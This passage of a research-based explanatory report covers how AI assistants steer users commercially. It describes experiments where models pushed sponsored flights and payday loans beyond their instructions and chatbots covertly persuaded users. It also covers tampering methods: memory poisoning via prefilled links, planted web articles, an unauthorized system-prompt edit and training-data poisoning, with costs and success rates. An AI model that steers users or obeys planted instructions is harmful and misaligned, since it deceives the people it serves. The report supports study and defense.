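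The leading models' rates ranged from 28% to 83% and depended on the customer's wealth, which was not part of their instructions. If the models had simply been obeying, their rates should have been similar and close to 100%. In the math and loan tests, the operator asked for promotion only where it was necessary for the user's benefit. A study service is not necessary once the problem is solved, so the models that recommended one went beyond their instructions.

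Wu and colleagues also added a sentence telling the model to act only in the customer's interest, only in the website's interest, or equally in both. Most models moved in the requested direction, but many still recommended the sponsored flight to some customers when told to act only for the customer. Under this instruction, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time. They can't have been following the instruction, but the prompt also still asked them to favor the sponsors, so they had to reconcile conflicting orders.

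The objection is partly right, because the operator created the conflict and a different system prompt would have protected many customers. But the choice of model also makes a large difference, and an operator that writes "act in the customer's interest" into its prompt can't know whether the instruction works without testing it.

### Newer models and a replication

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments in May 2026 on two of the original models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and on ten other models that are open-weight. The ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials on average. Their rates ranged from 17% for the small model Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B, released in February 2026. The even newer Qwen3.6-35B recommended it in 73% of trials. All ten recommended the sponsored flight more often to richer customers, but the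 gap was statistically significant in only three of the models when considered individually.

Another test told GPT-3.5 the customer's funds and the commission. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% barely changed its recommendations, but the customer's funds had a large effect. It recommended the sponsored flight to 10–15% of customers with $500, about 70% of those with $5,000 and around 90% of those with $200,000. The largest increase came between $500 and $5,000, when the customer became able to afford the ticket.

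Maier and colleagues present their estimate of GPT-3.5's general inclination, 0.81, as a close match for the original 0.86, but the two numbers seem to be on different scales. The 0.81 is in log-odds and corresponds to a probability of 69%. The original values appear to be probabilities, because a model that never chose the sponsored flight has a value of 0. The replication supports the overall pattern, but this match is probably a coincidence.

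The exact rates also depend on which judge scores the answers. Three judge models scored the same answers from the ten open-weight models and counted sponsored recommendations in 47%, 65% and 71% of them. Their rates for concealed sponsorship differed even more, at 5%, 33% and 34%. The original study's concealment figures come from a single judge, GPT-4o, so they are less certain than its figures for how often a model brought up the sponsored flight, a measure on which the judges mostly agreed.

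The ten models promoted payday loans in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs. These figures come from a keyword search that would also count an answer warning against payday loans. The researchers checked 30 answers by hand and estimated an error rate below 2%, but 30 answers are too few to rule out a rate of several percent.

Maier and colleagues then tested a sentence that customers could add, asking the model to list all the flights in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. It cut sponsored recommendations by the ten models from 46.9% to 1.0%. The paper's title attributes the drop to the table, but the sentence also told the model to choose by price, and that instruction alone worked almost as well (2.4%).

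Telling the model to disregard any request to favor sponsored airlines reduced the rate to 3.7%. Neither study reports trials without a sponsorship instruction, so neither directly measures the influence that Qiu and Mei define, but this result helps fill that gap. If the models had recommended the expensive flights for another reason, such as the airlines' reputations, they should have kept recommending them. They almost stopped, so the sponsorship probably caused most of the recommendations.

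### What the experiments cannot show about products on the market

Neither study tested a real booking site or a real operator's system prompt. The researchers wrote the instructions themselves, so the results show what models do when an operator asks for favoritism, but not how many operators do. The results don't contradict OpenAI's promise, because OpenAI says it keeps advertisers out of the model's instructions.

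The flight scenario is also simpler than most purchases. Price was almost the only difference between the two options, and the model could see both. A real operator could give the model only the sponsors' flights, so a customer who asked for a comparison table would see only those. On the other hand, a site that regularly overcharges its customers may lose them, which gives operators a reason for restraint that the experiment leaves out.

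The commercial models in these studies are out of date. Maier and colleagues could not get access to GPT-5.1 or GPT-5 Mini, and they left out Claude, Gemini and Grok. Nobody appears to have published the same tests on the current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Scale had mixed effects in the original study, so it is hard to predict how those models would do.

A user cannot tell from a recommendation alone whether someone paid for it. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) audited AI search tools on the market and found that they strongly favor well-known brands, both when they search the web and when they answer from what the model learned in training. An assistant that keeps suggesting the same airline may have a sponsor, or the text it draws on may mention that airline more often than its competitors.

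## How can someone tamper with what a tool recommends?

A company can try to make an assistant recommend it, without paying the operator, by changing something the assistant relies on, such as the user's stored memories, the web pages the assistant reads, the system prompt or the training data.

| Target | Who can reach it | Who gets the altered advice | How long it lasts | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
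| Memory | Anyone who gets a user to click a link or open a file | One user | Until someone deletes the entry | An entry in the user's memory settings |
| Web pages | Anyone who can publish online | Everyone whose question leads the assistant to the page | Until the assistant stops finding the page, sometimes after its deletion | Often a link in the answer |
| System prompt | The operator's staff | Every user of the product | Until the operator reverses the change | The operator's own records |
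| Training data | Anyone who can publish online, with little control over what gets in | Every user of the model, including in other companies' products | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model | A few texts among millions or billions |

Businesses already try to influence what AI tools store in memory and the web pages they read. The best-documented change to a system prompt came from inside a company. The evidence on tampering with training data comes from experiments.

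### Memory

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described a technique they call AI Recommendation Poisoning. Some companies put a "Summarize with AI" button on their websites that opens the reader's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request may also include an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If the assistant complies, it stores this instruction and may apply it weeks later. In Microsoft's hypothetical example, a finance chief clicks such a button on a blog post, later asks the assistant which cloud provider to choose, and commits millions to the company that planted the instruction.

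Over 60 days, the researchers found 50 distinct requests of this kind from 31 companies, in links emailed to people. All 31 were real businesses, not hackers or scammers, in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. One sold security products. Most wanted the assistant to treat them as an authority, but the most aggressive tried to store an entire sales pitch. Free tools generate the buttons, so a company needs little technical skill.

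These are attempts, and Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how often an assistant stored the instruction, or whether any recommendation changed as a result. It says the results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behavior that others had reported. On the other hand, a search of email links misses buttons that people see only on websites. Microsoft also sells the security software it suggests for finding such links, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

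A planted memory reaches only one user, but *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) points out that it influences every request for which the assistant recalls it. The paper also discusses attacks that don't require a click, in which an assistant reads planted text while doing a task and writes the bias into its own memory.

The user can find the memory entry but may not recognize it as planted. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes a screenshot from Microsoft's demonstration with a fictitious website. The assistant had filed the memory under "Interests" and recorded the site as the user's preferred source of productivity advice. A user who found this entry months later could easily assume it came from something they had told the assistant.

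Microsoft says its assistant, Copilot, blocks known patterns of this kind, separates the user's instructions from outside content, and lets users view and delete what it has stored. Separation may not help much against the buttons, because the link puts the company's words in the box where the user normally types. A more direct safeguard would be to ask the user to confirm before storing anything that arrived through a link. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has admitted that developers probably can't fully eliminate attacks that hide instructions in a model's input.

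### Web pages

Someone can tamper with an assistant's answers by planting a claim on a web page, without access to the user or the assistant. In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain spent about 20 minutes writing an article for his own website that ranked the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a made-up championship. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini repeated the ranking as fact, although Claude reportedly did not, according to The Donut's *It’s surprisingly easy to ‘hack’ the leading AI chatbots* (2026).

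Companies use the same method to sell things. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain says he found AI answers about a medical product that drew on a fake study its maker had put online. He also mentions research in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind and, in about 44% of cases, cited a company's own list that ranked the company first. Someone who reads only the assistant's summary may not see who wrote such a page, which they could find out by visiting it.

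Germain had chosen a subject on which no other source contradicted him. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article ranking herself first in a later contest, the AI tool still named Germain champion. He suspects his BBC article and several blog posts had strengthened his claim, even though the BBC article said the claim was false.

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an article's subject affects whether AI search tools cite it. In April 2026, the researchers posted articles on nine publishing platforms about an invented concept, an invented product and an existing debate about technology. Each article contained distinctive phrases or numbers that the researchers could recognize later. They then questioned ten AI search tools every day for a week, and eight cited the articles on the invented concept.

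Once a tool had cited an article on a topic for the first time, the later answers looked like this:

| Topic | Answers that cited a planted article | Answers that repeated its distinctive content |
|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Existing debate | 18.8% | 3.5% |

A planted article can therefore appear as a source without having much effect on the answer. The low figures for the existing debate suggest that a planted article has less effect when other people have already written about the topic, though the topics also differed in other ways. These results are good evidence that someone can introduce a new name to an assistant, but much weaker evidence that a company can displace well-known competitors. Liu and colleagues say they aren't claiming that anyone can reliably manipulate any answer they choose.

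To plant false articles, the researchers paid $14 to a service that promises clients more visibility in AI answers. Within 28 minutes, the service had published 13 posts about a research method that doesn't exist. Within another hour, the Chinese assistant Doubao cited one of them and repeated its invented details. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often such services succeed. In a longer test, the researchers deleted all their articles after 11 days, but some tools were still citing them when the test ended four days later.

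A single planted text can affect even a long research report that an assistant bases on dozens of searches. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that searches on the same topic often return the same few pages from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, where users write the content. The researchers simulated adding a comment of about 13 words to one such page, without changing the real page.

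Three open-source research tools mentioned the promoted name in 22% to 37% of their reports. The paper emphasizes a higher range, 38% to 51%, which covers only the runs in which the tool received the planted text. The rate in those runs varied by topic. The tools mentioned an invented roadside-assistance service in 45% to 100% of them, and an invented cryptocurrency investment in 0% to 30%. In a separate test with 460 questions about supplements, 10% of the reports mentioned a compound that doesn't exist.

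The researchers did not attack commercial tools, because that would have meant posting false claims on the live web. However, Google's Gemini Deep Research also relies on user-written pages, which made up 12.1% of its citations. 404 Media reports that Reddit moderators and Wikipedia editors already see large amounts of promotional content aimed at AI tools.

Models differ in how readily they recommend an unfamiliar company. ConsumerAffairs describes a test in which researchers at the marketing agency Fractl placed a made-up company among five real competitors in simulated search results. Six of nine models recommended it in 94% to 100% of runs. Claude Fable 5, the newest model in the test, consistently left it out, saying it could not verify the company. Fractl works in public relations and has an interest in how AI tools present brands, but the result suggests a model can reject a planted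 claim if it looks for independent confirmation.

Another defense is to block user-written sites. When Zhang and colleagues did this in one of the research tools, the planted comments could no longer reach it, but the tool also lost the real experience that people share on such sites. The reports' average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, though the researchers warn that this score mainly reflects how well the model writes. A filter for unnatural text failed because the planted comments were more fluent than the genuine ones.

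Liu and colleagues suggest that search tools limit their reliance on any one site and treat very new posts with more caution, but have not tested these ideas. Six of the ten companies or products they notified, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google AI, acknowledged the findings. Google and OpenAI also told Germain they knew about the problem and were working on it.

### Fake shops and poor judgment

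An assistant can send a shopper to a bad site even if nobody has tampered with its sources. In September 2026, the company Podqi asked three assistants where to buy products from 151 brands. Risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, according to *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026).

Podqi sells anti-counterfeiting services to brands, so it benefits from alarming results, and it defined risk broadly. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, explains that the company counted shops posing as a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits and abandoned web addresses that fraudsters might take over. It also counted answers that mentioned a site only to warn against it.

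About 9% of the 6,795 answers contained a risky shopping site. Of these, 57% recommended the site (about one in 20 of all answers), 34% listed it without comment and 9% advised against it. The share of answers with a risky site fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds of testing in the same month, which suggests that a single round is not very reliable. The questions were Podqi's own, and the test did not show whether any real shopper lost money.

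Some of the bad answers were simply mistakes. The assistants occasionally invented regional shops for brands that have none. Perplexity described an unrelated site as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed its goods were genuine. A counterfeit seller may also have built its site to attract search engine users, without assistants in mind.

The case of Russell & Bromley is closer to tampering. This British shoe and handbag retailer went into administration in January 2026, and the clothing chain Next absorbed it. Landymore reports that the brand no longer had an official website, so scammers set up copies for customers still looking for one. ChatGPT included such copies in its shopping results. Android Authority reports that people who ordered from the fake shops lost money and exposed their payment details. However, the scammers may have built the sites to fool shoppers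 directly, not to manipulate ChatGPT's recommendations.

Models can also fail to recognize obvious fraud. In a Christmas shopping test described in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026), nine models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of 6,156 runs, though Claude Opus never did. The test measured the models' judgment, not how often people plant such offers on real sites.

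The rate also depends on what testers ask and what they count. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports malicious links in 1.7% of AI answers to questions about the login pages of large banks and retailers. Netcraft also has a business interest in such results, but malicious links are a narrower category than the risky shops Podqi counted.

How to fix the problem depends partly on its cause. OpenAI can remove a fake shop when someone reports it, and TalkAndroid's *Fake Retail Sites Slip Into ChatGPT Shopping Results* says some flagged sites did disappear from ChatGPT's results. But an assistant that can't tell a real shop from a copy will soon recommend another fake. Checking a shop's address against a reliable record of the brand's official sites would help in both cases. In response to Podqi's test, Google and OpenAI said they were continuing to improve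 their accuracy and protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity pointed to its strong results in independent tests and acknowledged that no service is perfectly accurate.

### The system prompt

Few people can edit a product's system prompt, but a single edit can reach every user. On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into its answers on the social network X. Many of the questions it was answering had nothing to do with South Africa.

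In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI blamed an unauthorized change to its response bot's prompt. It said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated the company's policies. According to Neowin, someone made the change at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and bypassed the company's review process, but xAI did not say who. The false answers continued for several hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

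Only xAI can confirm that nobody had approved the change. The change was political and brought no obvious financial gain to whoever made it, but an insider with the same access could promote a product. The flight-booking experiments in the previous section show that one mildly worded instruction from the operator can steer many customers.

A commercial change would also be harder to notice. Users noticed the Grok incident quickly because the chatbot brought up South Africa in unrelated conversations. If an instruction favored one brand of running shoe only when someone asked about running shoes, every answer would be on topic and none would look wrong by itself.

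xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts, adding checks to stop employees from changing them without a review, and setting up a team to watch for problems around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Publication allows outsiders to spot a suspicious instruction, but only if the published text matches the one in use. Someone who can bypass the review of the live prompt might leave the public copy unchanged. The operator's internal log of who changed what, and when, is better evidence, but outsiders normally can't see it.

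Engadget notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change in February 2025, when Grok briefly censored certain sources. After the May incident, The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had reversed other changes to Grok's prompts because the chatbot gave racist replies. If xAI had approved those changes, they were not tampering, but they reached users in the same way.

### Training data

Someone can also build a preference into the model itself by tampering with its training text. For *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), researchers added invented conversations to a model's training text in which a user asked which of two products was better and the assistant always preferred the same one. They wanted the model to favor that product for every user, without needing a special word to trigger the preference.

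These researchers could put their text directly into the training set. An outsider has to publish it somewhere and hope that a developer collects it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of this for comments on web pages. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had a comment section. In 71.9% of those cases, the comment survived when software extracted the text of the page. Only 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters that developers use to choose training text. Multiplying the three gives the chance for a randomly chosen page:

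0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

To get 250 planted documents into the training set, someone would have to try about 190,000 pages, most of which would have no comment section. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting.

The number 250 comes from earlier research on backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it encounters a particular trigger. Creating a general preference for a brand may take far more. In Graf and colleagues' experiments on brands, planted text made up between 0.001% and 0.1% of all training text. For a model trained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.001% would be 10 million tokens, or very roughly 200,000 comments of the length they used. It isn't clear whether a brand preference depends more on the number of planted documents or on their share of the training text.

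The planted preferences partly survived the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The researchers took pairs such as Boeing and Airbus and tested which name each model assigned a higher probability in a sentence praising one of them. The smallest model kept about 40% of the original shift, while the larger ones kept less than 15%. The largest had 1.3 billion weights, which is tiny by commercial standards. If the decline continued with size, a commercial assistant might keep little of the preference, but a trend among small models is weak evidence for that. The test also didn't measure whether the models would recommend one company over the other when asked for advice.

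Planting text in training data is a poor investment for a business that wants more customers this year, compared with a $14 package of posts. A developer may take many months to collect the text, train a model and release it, and the business can't easily tell whether its own text made a difference. The method is more attractive to someone with patience and a large budget, because a preference the model does learn is hard to remove. The developer can't delete it like a memory or a line in a system prompt, and may have to retrain the model from scratch. Until then, every product built on the model may have the same preference.

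Developers' filters make the attack harder because they reject most pages that have comments, whether or not the comments were planted. Pages with planted comments passed 5.5% of the time and pages with ordinary comments 7.2%, which is not a significant difference. Some developers also have a model rewrite their training text. In a test by Graf and colleagues, this removed attacks that relied on nonsense or repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted claims meant to change a model's beliefs survived, probably because they read like ordinary opinions. After training, a developer that suspects a planted preference has to look for it in the finished model, which is difficult even with full access to the model's internal computations.

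## Can users tell when they are being served poorly?

Users usually can't tell from the conversation itself. In a shopping experiment, fewer than one in four people noticed that a chatbot was pushing certain products, and in a writing experiment, most participants missed the bias in the suggestions they received. General warnings made little difference in either experiment. Warnings about a specific passage during the conversation have worked better, but they require something that can recognize the manipulation. Unequal treatment is even harder to notice, because users never see the answers other people get.

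### Shopping

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495. The researchers had randomly chosen a fifth of the books as "sponsored" without telling participants. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

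Afterward, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the tool had favored. The detection score in the table is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Participants who had noticed no bias scored zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
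| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with an advance warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time, so a good position in the list had little effect. People chose sponsored books mainly because the chatbot persuaded them, and the five models did not differ reliably in how well they persuaded. Hiding its intent made the chatbot less effective, but it still led many more people to choose a sponsored book than neutral descriptions did.

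People mainly struggled to notice that anything was wrong. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, and 14.6% did when it hid its intent. Those who did notice were usually right about which books it was promoting.

Users watching for a sales pitch might also overlook how the models describe the books that aren't sponsored. The models praised the sponsored books, but they also attached caveats to the others or described them in a few flat words. The caveats and flat descriptions were the best predictors of whether a person chose a sponsored book, though this is only a correlation, since the researchers did not control when the models used each technique. Nearly every sponsored book received enthusiastic praise, so the study could not show how much the praise contributed.

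The labels may have helped a little. Of the people who saw them, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who didn't. This difference could be chance, but the margin of error also allows for a drop of about 12 points. The two groups took part a few weeks apart, so the comparison is less reliable. Some models presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. The low detection score in the labeled group is harder to interpret, because people may see a labeled promotion without thinking of it as bias.

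To find out how much people valued their choice, the researchers offered them $1 in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the versions. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups. In the search group it fell by about 1 point, which could be chance.

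The experiment by Salvi and colleagues is strong evidence that an assistant can redirect a choice, but it provides little evidence of how much a buyer loses. The sponsored books were chosen at random from those that matched the reader's request, so they should have suited people about as well as the rest. Salvi and colleagues also conclude that the chatbots created real conviction, but the average book in the catalog cost $7.40 and roughly two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to the book, so many of them can't have cared much which book they got.

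### Writing

A writing assistant can influence opinions as well as purchases. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) had people write about public issues while an assistant suggested sentence completions that favored one side. Across two experiments with 2,582 participants, people's own views were closer to the assistant's side afterward.

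In the first experiment, which had 1,485 participants, the autocomplete suggestions shifted people's views by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. About 30% of the people who saw the suggestions never accepted one, but their views shifted too, so rejecting the suggestions was not enough to avoid their influence.

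Reading the arguments can't fully explain the shift in opinion, though. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that showing people the suggestions as a fixed list had a weaker effect than offering the same content as they wrote. People who build an argument into their own text may come to regard it as their own.

Most participants did not recognize the bias or its effect on them. Some received a warning beforehand and others an explanation afterward, but neither reduced that effect.

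Corrections can work in other settings. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), nearly 4,000 Americans talked with a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. When the model argued for the theory, belief in it rose, but a later correction reversed the effect. The difference may be that a correction gives people a reason to reject a particular claim, while people who learn only that an assistant was biased still have to work out which of their current opinions came from it.

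### Eight weeks of covert argument

In both the shopping and the writing experiments, the steering was about the task participants were working on. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that ordinary use offers fewer opportunities to steer people. They gave 3,160 registered voters a chatbot for everyday use.

Participants first used the chatbot for four weeks to get to know it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their position.

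The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point with the covert arguments and by 21 points with the open conversation. The 1-point shift could be due to chance, although the broader measure, which combined three questions, gives slightly better evidence of a small effect.

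One reason is that basic income rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of the group's conversations. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third of the group had encountered the topic. The researchers then added economic news stories and suggested questions to the platform, but 40% of the group still never saw it mentioned.

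The rarity of covert arguments doesn't fully explain their small effect. Even among people who received one, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Users whose earlier conversations offered more openings received over twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for open arguments.

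A side experiment suggests that a hidden instruction can influence users more when they are already discussing the subject. Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk to a chatbot about social media and, for some participants, instructed the chatbot to present social media favorably. Attitudes shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect over the eight weeks, and some of the shift remained three weeks later.

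On five-point scales, users of the covertly persuasive chatbot rated it about 0.12 points more biased and 0.13 points more intent on persuading them than other users rated theirs. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it, though they trusted it about as much. Averages over hundreds of people can reveal differences this small, but no individual could rely on such a faint impression to detect bias. Participants knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which probably made them more alert than usual.

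### Unfamiliar choices and settled views

The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and the covert effect was no larger among people with weak opinions than among those with strong ones. The results therefore don't support the conclusion that covert steering works when the subject is an unfamiliar book but fails when it is a political opinion.

The experiments differ more clearly in what users had asked for. The book buyers wanted a recommendation, so every answer gave the model a chance to steer them, and they chose minutes later. People in the eight-week experiment usually wanted help with something else, and the argument about basic income came as an aside. The social media result fits this explanation because the hidden instruction there also concerned the subject of the conversation.

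Unfamiliarity with a product may still matter. A buyer who doesn't know the usual price or the main competitors has little to check the assistant's account against. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026), which uses records of people's real browsing and AI conversations, reports that assistants can move users toward brands they had not previously engaged with. But that finding does not come from comparing the same steering on familiar and unfamiliar products. An experiment could make that comparison by giving the same hidden instruction to an assistant that sells people their usual brand of coffee and to one that sells them their first heat pump.

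For now, the stronger evidence is about which kinds of request are risky. The risk is greatest when someone asks what to choose and soon acts on the answer, as with many questions about loans, hotels and salary offers.

### Warnings during the conversation

If people rarely notice steering, a second program could watch for it. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested such a program, an animated dog that sits beside the chat and barks at suspicious replies. The 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The chatbot was scripted to manipulate them in 10 of its 28 replies, for example by flattering them, claiming to have human memories or making a biased comparison.

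In one exchange, the chatbot described one hotel warmly in two or three sentences and gave its competitor a single plain sentence. The favored hotel had lower Google ratings and cost more. Both hotels were real, so participants could look them up.

Participants could flag any reply that seemed manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones. Neither briefing people beforehand nor warning them during the chat reliably changed this. Some people may have noticed the manipulation without flagging it, but a questionnaire afterward also found no reliable difference in awareness.

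The warnings did affect what people chose. Without the dog, participants followed the chatbot's manipulative suggestions 71.7% of the time. With a warning they could dismiss, the rate fell to 53.7%. Only 13% of participants in that group chose the worse hotel, compared with 50% without help. When participants had to reply to each warning in writing before continuing, they followed the suggestions 63.0% of the time. With either of two kinds of advance briefing, the rate was about 60%.

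Only the dismissable warning made a statistically reliable difference. But each group had just 30 people, and the hotel result was 4 people versus 15, so the study is too small to show that briefings or written replies are useless.

The dog also barked at about 4 of the 18 replies that were supposed to be harmless. A few of these may have been manipulative by accident, but human reviewers who checked a sample of replies meant to be harmless each found manipulation in only 2%. False alarms this frequent could put people off good advice or lead them to ignore the barking.

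A larger experiment found a stronger effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice on a subject like managing money. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful goal, such as pushing the user toward high-risk decisions. For about half the participants, an interface called DISARM labeled the chatbot's manipulative replies from the third one onward. Participants could click on a reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, the tactic named and the chatbot's possible aim explained.

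Participants rated their belief in a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Those without DISARM moved an average of 15.3 points toward the chatbot's goal, and those with it moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The DISARM group also trusted the chatbot's intentions much less.

DISARM's interface took its labels from a plan in which the chatbot had to write down its tactic before each reply, an advantage that a real product would not offer. In a pilot, two of the researchers tried to label 100 replies from the text alone and agreed only moderately with each other. A language model's labels barely matched theirs. The 78% is therefore an estimate of what accurate warnings could achieve, and nobody can yet produce such warnings from the conversation alone. AI Watchdog worked from the text, but it had to recognize only five kinds of manipulation, some of them blatant.

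Even users who had the labels often did not resist the chatbot. Smith and colleagues sorted the 1,927 messages from DISARM users and found no resistance in 40.5% of them. Users challenged the chatbot's motives in 4.6% of the messages and asked for sources or proof in only 1.1%. Users who resisted less tended to shift more, but they may simply have been easier to convince.

These results help explain why the warnings in the writing experiment failed. A warning that an assistant may be biased leaves people to find the bias themselves, and most can't. A "Sponsored" label is more specific, but it identifies only the product someone paid for and doesn't show that the assistant has left out the good points of every alternative. The live warnings drew attention to what was happening in a particular reply while the user could still choose differently.

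Neither interface could detect a disparity between users, however accurate it became. If an assistant suggests a lower salary to a woman than to a man for the same job, her conversation contains no flattery, pressure or hidden sponsor for the interface to label.

### When people can see the comparison

Even if users could see how an assistant treats different groups, they might let some of the differences pass, judging by people's reactions in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026).

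The researchers had GPT-5.4 play characters who differed in race, gender or political views and choose between two reasonable actions in everyday situations. Using 20 characters per group, they collected 506 situations in which the groups chose differently. In one, every very liberal character completed the census online, but only 25% of the very conservative ones did. The researchers rewrote situations that showed no clear difference and tried again, so the collection shows how varied such biases are but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

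They then showed 500 US adults pairs of cases from a set of 306 and asked which of the two more urgently needed a review for bias. People who saw the same pair made the same choice only 52.9% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. But taken together, the 8,010 choices ranked 36 cases reliably higher than the rest and 34 reliably lower, compared with about 17 such cases if people had chosen at random. Cases with higher stakes, and those in which every character in a group did the same thing, tended to rank higher.

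In 28 comments, participants explained that they had dismissed a difference because it seemed realistic. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this made women look frightened, while another thought that it "definitely fits." Other participants complained about results that contradicted a stereotype. When male characters called a child's caregiver more often than female ones did, one participant thought that women were more attentive to children, so the numbers must be wrong.

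The comments came from only 88 people, who were judging simulated characters, not advice to a user. They also had to say which case was more urgent, so a low rank does not mean they considered a case harmless. Still, the same habit could hide biased advice. A woman who finds parental leave near the top of her negotiating list may think it suits her because it matches what people expect women to want. Alexander and colleagues recommend recording disagreements and including people from the groups concerned, since an overall ranking can hide a minority's objection.

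### What a user can do

No experiment has compared all the precautions an ordinary user can take, so the following order is a judgment based on the evidence so far. The first steps are the most useful for one person making one decision.

1. Check prices, ratings and sources outside the tool. A few minutes with the two hotel listings would have exposed the bad recommendation in the AI Watchdog experiment. For a salary question, the equivalent is a published pay range for the job. This also catches poor advice that the tool gives to everyone. It is less reliable when the outside page is itself a fake shop or a company's own ranking, so the user has to check who wrote it. Asking the assistant for its sources helps only if the user then opens them.

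2. State the important criteria first, and ask for every option in a neutral table. In the flight experiments, such a request nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations when it also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable option. Stating the criteria first also guards against a less obvious kind of steering. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a test with simulated shoppers, examines an assistant that asks mainly about features on which the sponsor's product does well. The shopper can answer truthfully, and the assistant can recommend the best match for those answers, and the product may still be the wrong one. A table can't help if the operator has kept competitors out of the tool's catalog.

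3. Remove identity cues that have nothing to do with the request. For a salary question, the user can leave out her name and pronouns, switch off memory and describe her experience and the job in detail. This prevents some bias without the user having to prove that it exists, and the extra detail leaves the model less to guess. It is worth less for someone whose dialect or way of writing carries the cue. It can also backfire if the missing fact matters, as a pregnancy does in a medical question, or if the model treats an unknown user as a member of a better-off group.

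4. Look through the assistant's memory. This takes a minute, and deleting a planted preference or an irrelevant personal fact stops it from affecting later answers. But a planted entry can be hard to recognize, and a clean memory page reveals nothing about the system prompt, the training or the pages the assistant reads.

5. Put the same question to a tool from another company. If one travel assistant keeps naming an airline that the others never mention, the user has a reason to look for a sponsor. Agreement is much weaker evidence. All four models in the large salary experiment set lower targets for women, and all five in the book experiment could steer buyers, so several tools can share the same fault. Two products may also run on the same model under different names.

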